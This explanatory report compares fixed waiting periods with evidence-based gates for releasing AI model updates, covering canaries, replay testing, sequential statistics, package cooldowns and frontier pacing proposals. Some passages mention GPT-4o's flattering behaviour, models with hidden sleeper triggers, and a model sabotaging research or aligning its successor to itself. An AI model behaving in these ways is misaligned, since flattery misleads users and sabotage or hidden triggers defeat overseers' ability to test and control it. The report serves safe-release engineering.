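# Promoting AI model updates on test evidence or after a fixed waiting period

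## How a model update is released and the ways it can fail late

An AI model in public use seldom stays the same for long. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after launching it in ChatGPT in May 2024, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A model update can change the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. It can also rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the user's words), change a default setting, add a tool, or replace the serving software that runs the model on its hardware. Treating all of these as updates has a precedent in ordinary software. Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services (AWS), in a 2020 article that AWS (2021) reprinted, described putting configuration changes through the same safeguards as code, since either can break a live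 service.

Before an update reaches everyone, its developer usually moves it through larger and larger groups of users or uses. Each move is a promotion, and a condition the update must meet first is a gate. A gate can be a length of time, such as seven days under observation, or an amount of evidence, such as a number of test cases with a limit on failures. Engineers have long disagreed about how to set gates. In *Software Deployment, Speed, and Safety*, the AWS engineer Brooker (2022) counts two questions among the biggest controversies in his field: how long to wait between steps, and whether to measure the wait in clock time, requests or coverage.

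Sometimes a developer's customers also decide whether to accept an update. Many companies build products on a model that another company hosts, and the host may change it without announcing a new version. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that these customers write down how the model is allowed to behave in their product, test for the risks that matter to them, and block any update that fails the tests.

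### The stages of a release

Suppose that a developer has retrained a chat model to give shorter answers. The developer first evaluates it offline by giving the old and new versions the same prompts and comparing their scores. The aim is to find regressions, which are tasks that the old version did acceptably and the new one does worse. GitHub runs more than 4,000 offline tests on Copilot, its coding assistant, most of them automatically. For the model behind Copilot's code completions, GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes tests that run the suggested code, and then a second language model that scores each suggestion for quality, relevance and helpfulness. At this stage, it is natural to decide whether the update advances based on its scores. A fixed waiting period would add little information, because the prompts do not change from day to day.

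Next, the developer's own staff use the update in their daily work. GitHub switches some of its employees to a candidate model, and OpenAI has experienced testers spend time with each candidate in what it calls "vibe checks". The developer can end this stage after a fixed period, such as a week of staff use, or once staff have finished a set number of tasks and the testers approve. Staff learn more when they use the same software as the public. After a run of faults in its coding product Claude Code in spring 2026, Anthropic promised in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that more of its employees would use the exact public build.

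Developers can then test the update on real requests without showing its answers to users. One way is replay, which OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes as taking recent conversations, removing the old model's last answer, having the candidate write a new one, and searching the new answers for misbehaviour. Across several releases, the typical forecast of how often a known misbehaviour would occur was off by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, which *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, attributes mainly to differences between the replay software and the live system. The method also produces only one answer per conversation, so it does not show how a user would have replied.

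Shadow traffic is similar but uses live requests. The developer sends a copy of each request to the candidate and discards the candidate's answer. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's guide to running reliable services, calls this "teeing" and warns that the two versions can interfere with each other, for instance through a shared cache. Both techniques suit an evidence gate. Replay suits one especially well because a developer with enough computers can work through a month of old conversations in much less than a month.

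A canary release sends a small share of live traffic to the update and keeps the rest on the old version as a control. This limits harm while the developer compares the two. In Google's worked example, a faulty release fails 20% of the requests it handles, but with 5% of traffic on the canary, the service as a whole fails 1% of requests. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives a typical procedure for a changed prompt, in which the developer sends it 5–10% of traffic, watches error rates, delays and user feedback for 24–48 hours, and restores the old prompt immediately if they worsen.

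That recipe includes a soak period, or bake time, during which an update runs under observation for a fixed time before promotion. AWS's *Deployment guardrails for updating models in production* describes a simple version. The customer sets the length of the "baking period" and chooses the alarms. If no alarm goes off before the period ends, the system moves the remaining traffic to the new model. GitHub ships a new completions model only when live comparisons show a statistically significant improvement, so an absence of alarms would not be enough.

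A developer can also attach both conditions to one promotion. Liguori's article, as quoted in Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code*, includes a minimum count in the bake time, such as "at least 100 requests" to a particular function. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a scheme for AI agents that modify themselves, recommends logging the canary's start and end times and the volume it handled. It also bars the candidate from changing itself during the canary, since the developer would then be watching a different version from the one that passed the tests.

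Wider release follows, in one step or several. AWS releases updates in waves and waits longer after the early waves than the later ones. OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o much faster, starting on a Thursday and finishing on the Friday. The company monitored the model for two days and saw that it had become too eager to please. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday to soften the effect, and on Monday began rolling back to the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours. As Brooker points out, a rollback cannot undo the damage if a faulty version has already corrupted or leaked data.

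### Rare, slow and triggered failures

Some faults pass through several of these stages before they show. The reasons vary, and they affect whether more testing or more time would help.

A rare failure has a small probability on each input, whatever the date. On 25 August 2025, Anthropic misconfigured some of the servers that run its Claude models. The servers then occasionally assigned a high probability to text that did not belong, and a few people who asked questions in English found Thai characters in the middle of the answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* dates the rollback to 2 September. Such a fault is present from the first hour, but a short test may include too few inputs to trigger it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that an evaluation typically contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public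 use handle billions a day. Statistics can be used to calculate the lowest failure rate that a test of a given size can rule out.

A slow failure appears only after time passes, state accumulates or conditions change. The same postmortem describes one. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the misrouting far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. A seven-day soak that started with the fault would have ended 17 days before that change. A much larger test in early August would have encountered the fault only at its lower rate. Conditions can also drift, meaning that inputs, surroundings or behaviour change gradually and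 make earlier test results less valid. Drift is one reason a model's results can change while its weights stay the same.

The third kind of failure appears only after a trigger. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code so that, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software would clear the model's older reasoning once to reduce costs. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning at every later turn. The model lost its record of why it had made earlier edits, and users saw it forget and repeat itself. However many sessions were tested, only those with a pause of more than an hour could have revealed the bug, and a handful of them might have been enough. The model itself can also have sleeper behaviour, which is unwanted behaviour that appears only with a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a date, and testers may not know what that trigger is.

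A fault can be of more than one kind. The Claude Code bug was triggered, and it was also slow in that an hour had to pass, although that hour fell within a single session and could pass on the day of release. If few users return to a session after a break that long, the bug is also rare across all traffic. Behaviour that depends on a future date is both triggered and slow.

### Exposure and recognition

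Much of the disagreement between timers and evidence thresholds turns on a simple relation. Exposure is the number and variety of inputs that an update has handled, in tests or in live use. For a canary, the number is:

exposure = traffic per day × share of traffic × days

A seven-day soak at 1% of traffic covers 700,000 conversations on a service with 10 million a day, but only 70 on a service with 1,000 a day. At 1%, the smaller service would need about 190 years to reach 700,000. Sending all its traffic to the update would still give only 7,000 conversations in a week, and would expose every user to the risk. As an extreme case, Brooker notes that waiting does not help if nobody uses the new version, because software faults mostly appear when the system does work.

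A count of requests doesn't measure their variety. Thousands of near-identical requests exercise less of a model than the same number of different ones, so Google advises that a service with uniform requests needs less traffic in its canary. Google also notes that performance faults tend to appear only under heavy load, so a canary run on a quiet night is likely to miss them. Usage also varies with the season, so a developer who relies on a count has to decide which requests to include. Brooker doubts that anyone can always know this in advance.

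Exposure also helps little unless someone or something would recognise the failure. For replay, Williams and colleagues separate the sample-size problem of whether the sample contains the misbehaviour from the auditing problem of whether the search would find it. The expected number of detections is the expected number of failures multiplied by the share that monitoring catches. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations should appear about seven times in 700,000. If monitoring catches one case in ten, the developer can expect to see fewer than one.

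The GPT-4o update shows how a fault can go unrecognised even as more people use a model. Before the rollout, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and tracked their ratings, usage and preferences in side-by-side comparisons. These users seemed to like it. The fault was sycophancy, a tendency to flatter and agree, and OpenAI's launch checks did not test for it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable numbers. Taking the same measurements for longer, or with more users, could well have produced more approval.

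Even an attentive developer may not see a clear sign of trouble. Burns (2025), in *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models*, observes that a new model or prompt is rarely plainly "working" or "broken". Some answers get better and some get worse, and a regression shows only in the aggregate. A fault can therefore go undiscovered for weeks. Users began to complain in early August 2025, around the time the routing error started, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It did not open the investigation that found the bugs until late in the month.

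Better detection can shorten that gap without more traffic or more days. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had AI models look for conversations in which the user's mood got worse and work out whether ChatGPT had caused it. Those conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and in some cases the user appeared not to have noticed anything wrong. However, the method may well miss flattery, the fault that got through in April 2025, because flattery tends to please people.

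Arguments about release gates often confuse two questions. The first is whether evidence can replace waiting. If replay or a larger canary gives an update as much exposure in one day as a seven-day soak would, a developer needs to know whether the other six days could still reveal anything. The second is how much evidence a given change needs. That depends partly on the change's reach, meaning how many behaviours, users and downstream systems it can affect. New weights can alter every answer, while a corrected label in one tool may alter almost none. A developer who is sure that evidence can replace waiting therefore still has to decide whether 700,000 conversations are enough for a particular update.

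## The case for a fixed waiting period

A test-based gate can stop an update only for failures that somebody thought to measure. OpenAI's launch checks in April 2025 had no test for flattery, so raising the pass mark would not have held back the GPT-4o update. People who favour a fixed wait use cases like this to argue that if an update has to run for a week before more users get it, faults that nobody tested for have time to show up in other ways, perhaps through a complaint, an unexpected bill or a colleague who finds the answers odd.

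Supporters of a fixed waiting period also argue that it is harder to dispute than a test result. By the time an update is ready, its developer may have announced a launch date, which gives staff a reason to challenge a disappointing result. They can say that the sample was unlucky or the threshold too strict. A developer can also set a waiting period before everyone agrees on how to measure the risk, which is useful when no good measure exists.

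### Timers in cloud software

Cloud engineers have built the waiting period into standard tools. Argo GitOps Promoter, for example, moves software changes through a series of environments, which are separate copies of a system ranging from development to the live service. Its *Timed Commit Status Controller* describes a gate that stays "pending" until the current version has run in an environment for a duration set by the team. In the basic example, a change must run for one hour in development and four hours in staging, a rehearsal copy of the service, before it can move on. If a newer change arrives in the meantime, the clock restarts, so a team that keeps patching its candidate has to wait longer.

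The timer doesn't depend on traffic or errors, so a staging environment that nobody uses passes after four hours, just as a busy one does. Teams can add other conditions. Argo's fuller example combines waits of two and eight hours with automatic health checks and a person's approval. The duration is only a line in a settings file, so a manager in a hurry can have it shortened, but this means changing a written rule, which is harder to do quietly than interpreting a test score generously.

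AWS uses longer waits. Liguori's article on hands-off deployments gives typical minimums, which Graphite quotes. A pipeline waits at least one hour after each "one-box" stage, in which the new code runs on a single machine or a similarly small part of the service. It waits at least 12 hours after the first group of regions and at least two to four hours after each later group. With five later groups, a release would spend at least 22 hours waiting, not counting the one-box stages. The minimum request counts described earlier also apply.

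AWS's customer guidance *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* also lists two kinds of haste as bad habits: making rapid follow-on releases with no bake time, and abandoning an established plan "in favor of accelerated timelines".

### Longer soaks for AI products

Waits of a few hours work for faults that cause errors soon after the code starts running. Tian Pan's *AI Feature Soak Windows* (2026) argues that products built on language models often fail more gradually and need a much longer wait. Pan would start with a canary release of one to two weeks, raising the update's share of traffic from 1% to 25%, with automatic rollback if answers become slow, malformed or too expensive. The update would then go to all users, and the team would watch it for another four to eight weeks before declaring the release a success. The old version would stay on standby throughout.

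Pan is mainly worried about trends. Suppose a model's refusal rate rises by half a percentage point each week. Each weekly change is too small to distinguish from noise, but after eight weeks the rate is four percentage points higher. Other problems appear with new users. A personnel chatbot that did well on payroll questions may invent answers when staff ask about a newly announced share plan. Business customers who run end-of-quarter reports will not try the update on that work until the quarter ends.

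Pan also writes that the first significant signs of drift tend to appear in weeks two to four on systems with more than 10,000 queries a day, and after six to eight weeks on systems with medium traffic. Pan gives no data for these figures or for the recommended four to eight weeks, so they are best read as one engineer's rules of thumb.

Some of Pan's examples support better measurement more than they support waiting. In one, a new prompt scores 3% higher on tests but makes the average answer 200 tokens longer (a token is a word or part of a word). The team notices only in week four, when traffic has tripled and the bill has grown, but a team that recorded answer length would have seen the increase on the first day. The quarterly reports are a stronger case for waiting, because a team can't observe in January how customers will use the product at the end of March.

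Pan's soak also differs from the AWS waits because it begins after every user has the update. It delays the announcement of success and the deletion of the old version, so it can shorten the time a slow fault lasts but does not reduce the number of people exposed to it. Pan considers this worthwhile because teams tend to delete the old version as soon as the canary ends, and then have no version to return to if a fault appears in week six. An eight-week soak is harder to fit into a planning cycle than a two-week canary, so managers start asking whether the work is finished. Pan therefore recommends giving the soak a name, a place in the project plan and a written rule against deleting the old version early.

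Even so, Pan also requires an update to pass a checklist at the end of the soak. Among other things, the refusal rate must have moved by no more than half a percentage point, and the team must have observed each seasonal group of users for at least one full cycle. Larger developers have also taken up the idea of soaking AI updates. Anthropic promised soak periods in April 2026, after the faults in Claude Code.

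### Waiting periods for frontier models

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a waiting period with a different purpose, which was to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. The proposal is one of five principles for laws on the most capable AI models in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). If a model was significantly more capable than its predecessors, no one could use it to improve future frontier models for "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Lifland (2026) quotes the proposal in full in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

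Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

The main purpose of both waits is to slow the growth of AI capabilities. They restrict one use of a model but don't require anyone to look for faults, so a model could finish its 60 days without being tested and still satisfy this rule.

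A waiting period could still give people time to find faults. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed a similar but longer wait in *How to pace the US frontier*. Companies would have to wait, perhaps nine months, after training a model before using it for AI research. They would then probably release models to the public before using them in their own research, so outsiders could see how a model behaves before it helps build the next one. The wait would also delay any opportunity for a model to sabotage research or train its successor to serve its own aims. Ideally, the rule would exempt testing, safety research and monitoring so that staff could study the model during the wait.

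How much they would learn depends heavily on when the waiting period starts. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million conversations a day, a model released at the start of a 60-day wait would handle 600 million conversations before it could work on its successor. Anthropic's 14 days start at the end of training, when a model may have no public users. Most of the evidence from those two weeks would then have to come from staff and invited testers. Some of the testers could come through Amodei's other principles, which include mandatory outside testing and evaluators who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access.

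The published responses focus on how much time the waits would gain. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. These are medians from a forecasting model, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high. The estimate for the longer wait also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. For comparison, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would gain about a year.

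Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly short. If six generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point at which Anthropic can no longer stop it, six 14-day waits would delay that point by 84 days, and only if research stood still during each wait. Häggström also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do the same, and would prefer the company to stop altogether. Amodei calls stopping infeasible and undesirable. Lifland also wants a longer wait but regards the 14-day trial as useful practice.

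These objections count against a 14-day wait as a way to slow model updates. They apply less to its use as an inspection period, since a large team with good tools might learn a great deal about a model in two weeks.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, gives the fullest argument for choosing a wait over a requirement to show that the model is safe. Under safety-case-based pacing, a company has to convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control, and must halt development if it fails. Westover objects that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while under strong pressure to let the work continue. Dangerous models would then probably pass, and the company could cite the official approval. Complicated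 standards would also let auditors favour one company over another.

Westover describes another problem, which even perfect audits of each release would not solve. A company that stops only when a model becomes too dangerous to release already has that model or the recipe for it, and thieves may take either. As a stopgap, Westover suggests simpler limits, such as barring AI research from using models less than six months old.

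This is the strongest argument for a timer, because it applies where tests are weakest. A timer still requires some judgement, but on easier questions than whether a model is safe. Amodei's version requires someone to decide whether a model's capabilities are "significantly greater" than before. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that under any version, auditors have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research.

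The same group thinks a well-run system of safety cases would be better than a waiting period. If a company catches a model trying to align its successor to itself, slowing down probably helps, but the company needs to withdraw the model until it has a remedy. The preference for a waiting period therefore depends on risk assessment being poor now, and should weaken if the methods improve.

### Evidence from dependency cooldowns

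None of these proposals includes a count of the faults that waiting has caught, but ordinary software offers something closer to one. Most programs depend on packages, which are code that other people publish in public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Attackers sometimes take over a popular package and publish a malicious version, and automatic update tools may fetch it within minutes. A dependency cooldown is a rule to ignore any new version until it has been public for a set number of days.

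William Woodruff argued for cooldowns in November 2025 by examining ten prominent attacks. In eight of them, the attackers had less than a week to do damage, according to Nesbitt (2026), in *Package managers need to cool down*, so a seven-day wait would have blocked most of the ten. GitHub found a similar pattern in 21 widely reported incidents from 2018 to 2026. In one, from September 2025, an attacker poisoned chalk, debug and around a dozen other packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. The bad versions stayed up for roughly two hours, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. In July 2026, GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced a default three-day wait in Dependabot, its tool for proposing package updates. Security fixes are exempt.

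Both counts cover only attacks that people found and reported, so they over-represent those caught quickly. Others have lasted far longer. According to *CHASE* (2026), a package that stole passwords for AWS accounts was on PyPI from March 2021 until November 2024 and was downloaded 37,100 times. The timeline in Enck (2026), in *Securing the Software Supply Chain*, shows that the backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool, was added in February 2024 and discovered on 28 March, at least four weeks later. Ordinary security mistakes take even longer to find. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) puts the median time from the release of a vulnerable version to the publication of the vulnerability at about 71 months, far longer than any practical cooldown.

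A short wait works well against conspicuous attacks on popular packages because many people are looking at them. GitHub says a cooldown does little against a backdoor that an attacker plants and leaves dormant. Such a backdoor is the closest equivalent in ordinary software to sleeper behaviour in a model.

Cooldowns also support the claim that people find a timer easy to adopt. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,462 popular projects for ten months after GitHub introduced the option. Only 135 adopted it, but none had abandoned it completely by the end. Nearly all chose a single general delay, most often seven days, and very few set different delays for major and minor updates.

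The popularity of seven days is weak evidence that seven is the right number. Of the 75 projects that adopted a cooldown purely for security, 43 were responding to a warning from an automatic code checker. Nesbitt reports that one such checker, zizmor, treats anything under seven days as too short by default. Waits in other tools range from two hours for extensions to Microsoft's VS Code editor to 21 days for upgrades proposed by the security company Snyk. Tanaka and colleagues did not measure whether the cooldowns had stopped any attacks.

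Another difficulty is that a cooldown needs exemptions, because users need security fixes quickly. Readers commenting on *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) pointed out that if a package's maintainer can mark a release as urgent, so can an attacker who has taken over the maintainer's account. AI developers are unlikely to face that exact attack, but they will sometimes want to release a repair before the soak period ends, and the repair is itself an untested update.

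The most serious objection is that waiting may work only because other people do not wait. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* (Paterson, 2026) argues that anyone who uses a cooldown, a fixed wait before installing a new version, relies on less careful users to install it first and suffer any attack it contains. If everybody waited seven days, the attack might begin on the eighth. A proposal that quad shared on the forum Lobsters would replace cooldowns with phased rollouts for the same reason.

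Woodruff replies that security companies do most of the detecting, rather than early users. These companies scan new packages as they appear and have a commercial reason to find malware first. In a Lobsters thread about Paterson's essay, Woodruff said that scanning firms had detected the 2026 attacks on Trivy, a security scanner, and LiteLLM, a tool for connecting to language models. Some users became victims, but the firms did not rely on them to discover the attacks.

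Automatic scanning on this scale is feasible. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector that scanned 91,949 PyPI packages in 37 days. It found about 2.5 malicious packages a day and raised only about two false alarms a day for a person to check.

Paterson also thinks scanners are getting better, and proposes giving them time to work before anyone is exposed. The registry would hold each new package in an upload queue, where scanners and volunteers could examine it before its public release. Debian, a long-established version of the Linux operating system, already makes new packages wait two to ten days before they enter its testing edition. Woodruff agrees that a queue would be better than cooldowns but doubts that registries can easily take away instant publication now that people expect it.

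An AI developer can arrange such a queue more easily than a public registry can, because it controls when its own updates go out. It can hold an update back and use the time for replay tests and outside evaluation. However, it has to organise that work itself, because only people it gives access to can examine an unreleased model, whereas any security company can download and scan a new npm package. If the developer assigns nobody to examine the update, a week in the queue only delays the release.

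## The case for promoting an update on accumulated evidence

A developer who holds an update for seven days usually wants to gather information, such as enough conversations to reveal the common faults. The number of days is a poor measure of how much information the developer has gathered. As in the earlier example, a seven-day soak can cover 700,000 conversations on a large service and 70 on a small one. Supporters of evidence gates want the rule to specify the information required, so that the developer promotes the update once it has that information, whether that takes an hour or two months.

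Promoting an update on evidence also requires the developer to decide what to measure and how bad a result would have to be to stop the release. A rule such as "Watch it for a week" lets the developer put off both decisions. If the rule is instead "Promote the update if we are 95% confident that failed answers have risen by no more than a tenth", a statistician can use it to estimate how many users to include.

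### Controlled rollout at Microsoft

Software companies often release a new version to successive groups of users, called rings, from the company's own staff to the general public. Traditionally, engineers leave the version in each ring for a while, read the comments, and compare crash rates with those from before the release. Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Velocity*, argue from their work at Microsoft that this method is slow and insensitive. Crash rates vary with holidays and the day of the week, so the comparison can reliably detect only changes of about 10% or more. Teams had no principled way to decide how long a version should stay in a ring, so they improvised.

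The proposed alternative, controlled rollout, runs an experiment in each ring of users. Microsoft assigns users at random to the new version or the old one and compares the two groups over the same days. A holiday affects both groups alike, so engineers will not mistake its effect for the update's. If the new version meets criteria set in advance, the whole ring gets it and an experiment begins in the next ring.

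| Ring | Users | Usual length | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogfood (the product's developers and staff volunteers) | Under 100 to several hundred | Days to 1 week | About 10% |
| Internal (staff who use the product regularly) | Hundreds to thousands | Up to 1 week | About 10% |
| Insiders (outside volunteers) | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2–4 weeks | About 3% for crashes and similar faults, 1% for the main measures of success |
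| Production (the public) | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2–4 weeks or longer | About 0.5% |

To work out how many users an experiment needs, a team can use a standard approximation:

n ≈ 16σ² ÷ (Δμ)²

Here n is the number of users in each group, μ is the metric's average, and σ is its standard deviation, which measures how much it varies between users. Δ is the smallest relative change the team wants to detect. With the multiplier of 16, the test detects a change of that size about 80% of the time and raises a false alarm about 5% of the time when nothing has changed.

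Suppose the metric is the length of a chat model's answers, and its standard deviation is half its average. Detecting a 10% change takes 16 × 0.5² ÷ 0.1² = 400 users in each group. Detecting a 10% rise in a failure that affects only 2% of users takes many more. The variance, σ², is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, and the rise moves the average by just 0.002, so n is 16 × 0.0196 ÷ 0.002² = 78,400. Because Δ is squared, detecting a 5% rise would take four times as many users, or 313,600 in each group.

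The 10% comparison therefore needs 156,800 users across both groups. A service that adds 100,000 new users a day to the experiment would reach that number in less than two days, while one that adds 2,000 a day would need about 11 weeks. With a seven-day timer, the first service would wait more than four times as long as the comparison requires, and the second would release its update having enrolled less than a tenth of the users it needs.

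Extra days can also add few new users. In Microsoft's Dogfood ring, seven days were enough to detect a 10% change in a typical crash metric. A second week added only about 20% more users, presumably because most people in the ring had already tried the new version. Xia and colleagues put the smallest detectable change after 14 days at about 8%, although by their formula 20% more users would lower it only to about 9%. They judged the gain too small to justify another week.

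They then checked this choice against several months of Microsoft Office releases in 2018. In the two staff rings, 35% of rollouts produced a significant change in a guardrail metric (one that should not get worse, such as the crash rate). The change was significant within three days in 79% of those cases and by the seventh day in the rest. Most of these rollouts had no 14-day results, so the team estimated that a second week would have added significant changes in just 3% of rollouts.

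That estimate assumes that an effect stays the same size in the second week as in the first. It is good evidence that another week adds little precision about faults that are already present, but it provides no evidence about failures that develop slowly.

Experiments can also correct false impressions from the comments users make during a soak period. In 2017 the Word team tried opening documents on Android devices in a "mobile view" with larger text. Most of the outside volunteers who commented liked it because it made editing easier. But engagement rose only among the about 30% of users who had created or edited a document, and fell among those who just read. Quick switches away from the default view rose by 13%, and Microsoft redesigned the feature. Waiting longer for comments might not have revealed the problem, since people who leave feedback tend to be more active users.

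Even so, Microsoft kept some minimum times. Most experiments in the Insiders ring run for two weeks, partly to gather enough users and partly because some metrics take time to measure. Seven-day retention, for example, depends on whether people are still active a week later. An experiment using such a metric typically has to run at least twice as long as the period the metric covers, however many users it has.

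### Checking results as they arrive

The sample-size formula assumes that the developer analyses the results once, at the end. Few developers would wait that long if a canary seemed to be harming people. But if they check every hour with an ordinary significance test, they will get many false alarms. The test has a 5% chance of a false alarm at a single check, and each extra check adds another opportunity for one because the measured difference between two identical versions fluctuates by chance as data arrive.

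In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) show how quickly false alarms add up when tests are repeated. They simulated 100 canaries in which the old and new versions were identical, and ran two ordinary tests after every pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. One test raised a false alarm in 64 of the canaries and the other in 57. The three work at Netflix, where they had seen developers repeat tests this way, hoping to catch faults early.

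Repeated checking can also let bad updates through. Some teams require a statistically significant improvement before they promote an update, as GitHub does for its completions models. A team that checked for significance every day and stopped at the first significant result would sometimes promote an update that improved nothing.

A sequential test solves the problem by using a margin of error that is wide enough to hold at every sample size at once. When a developer estimates what share of observations falls below a given value, such as the share of videos that start within a second, the ordinary margin after n observations is √(ln(2/α) ÷ 2n), where α is the accepted chance of error. Netflix uses a margin that the statisticians Howard and Ramdas derived:

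0.85 × √[(ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) ÷ n]

With α at 5% and 1,000 observations, the ordinary margin is about 0.043 and the sequential margin is about 0.087. The sequential test therefore needs roughly four times as much data for the same precision, but it lets the developer check the results after every observation while keeping the chance of any false alarm during the whole canary at or below 5%. In the simulation, the sequential test raised no false alarms.

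Large faults tend to appear long before this drawback matters. One Netflix canary contained a bug that stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after about 11 seconds. In another, a change increased the median delay before videos started by somewhere between 11 and 255 milliseconds, and the test detected the problem after about 65 seconds. Netflix's previous fixed-size tests would have taken 30 minutes or more in both cases.

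Lindon and colleagues also provide a rule for passing an update. The developer chooses a tolerance, which is the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The canary succeeds once the margin of error is narrow enough to rule out a larger difference, and the developer can calculate beforehand the maximum number of observations this could take. This is stricter than the AWS baking period, which an update can pass even if hardly anyone has used it.

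Netflix can get a result in seconds because it has heavy traffic and uses measures that a computer records immediately. The test takes much longer for a rarely used device, and viewing habits may change in that time, which would break one of the test's assumptions. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) presents a sequential test on event counts that allows the rate of events to vary over time. AI developers face a further delay because many of the faults they care about, such as wrong or flattering answers, have to be identified by a person or another model reading the answer.

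### Evidence-Governed Evolution

A model can also get better at one task and worse at another, and the model that grades its answers can be mistaken. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* sets out a gate for both problems. Its author, the independent researcher Subodh Lonkar, calls the scheme Evidence-Governed Evolution (EGE). Lonkar designed it for self-modifying agents, but the same principles can apply to new weights. It works as follows:

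1. The developer freezes the candidate. By this point the metrics, the pass marks and the method of analysis are already settled.
2. The developer draws fresh test cases that played no part in producing the update, and runs both versions on the same cases. Pairing them removes some of the variation between easy and hard cases.
3. The update must show a real gain over the current version on at least one main objective. A gain that is statistically detectable but too small to matter does not count.
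4. On every protected ability, any loss must stay within a set tolerance. Here the comparison is with a fixed reference version, which may be older than the current one.
5. The developer corrects both comparisons for evaluator error. On a separate sample, the everyday evaluator's scores are set against those of a more trustworthy procedure, such as an automatic check with a definite answer or a panel of people who do not know which version they are judging.
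6. The update must pass checks that no score can outweigh, such as limits on which data and tools the agent may use.
7. The surviving candidate goes to a canary with its own criteria. If it meets them, it becomes the new version. Otherwise, the developer restores the old one.

For steps 3 to 5, EGE uses a cautious estimate of the difference between the versions:

cautious estimate = measured difference − sampling margin − upper estimate of the evaluator's optimism

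If the evaluator scores the new version too high because of its style, the correction removes the excess. The developer has to repeat the correction for every candidate, since each new version may bias the evaluator's scores in a different way.

EGE also limits what a developer can gain by trying again. If 100 useless updates each had a 5% chance of passing, about five would get through. EGE instead spreads a single 5% allowance over every test of every candidate, and the shares never add up to more than 5%, however many candidates there are. The tenth candidate's share is a hundredth of the first's, so later candidates need stronger evidence.

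The fixed reference in step 4 deals with losses that accumulate. Suppose that each update may be up to two points worse at arithmetic than the one before. After 20 updates the model could be 40 points worse, although every update passed. If the developer compares all 20 with the same reference, the last can be no more than two points below it. Eventually the developer will want a newer reference, and EGE treats that replacement as a test with its own tolerance. The total loss from the original version is then at most:

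ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ

Here ε is the tolerance for updates compared with the current reference, and each ρ is the tolerance for one change of reference. If ε is two points and the reference changes three times, with a tolerance of one point each time, the model can end up at most five points below where it started, however many updates came in between.

The bound covers only the abilities that the developer chose to protect, and it assumes that the metric and the mix of tasks stay the same. Within those limits, it offers an alternative to Pan's long soak for gradual decline caused by a series of updates. It doesn't help when the model stays the same but its users or surroundings change.

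The scheme needs a lot of test cases. In Lonkar's planning example, with three tests and a true effect 0.10 above the pass mark on a scale from 0 to 1, the first candidate needs 16,913 ordinary cases per test and another 67,651 to calibrate the evaluator. By the hundredth candidate, the total per test is 231,929. The figures are deliberately cautious, and sharper statistical methods might reduce them. But if people had to judge the calibration cases, they would have to check about 200,000 comparisons for the first candidate's three tests. EGE is much more practical where a computer can check the answers, as with code that either runs or fails. Replaying old conversations, as OpenAI does, could supply many of the inputs.

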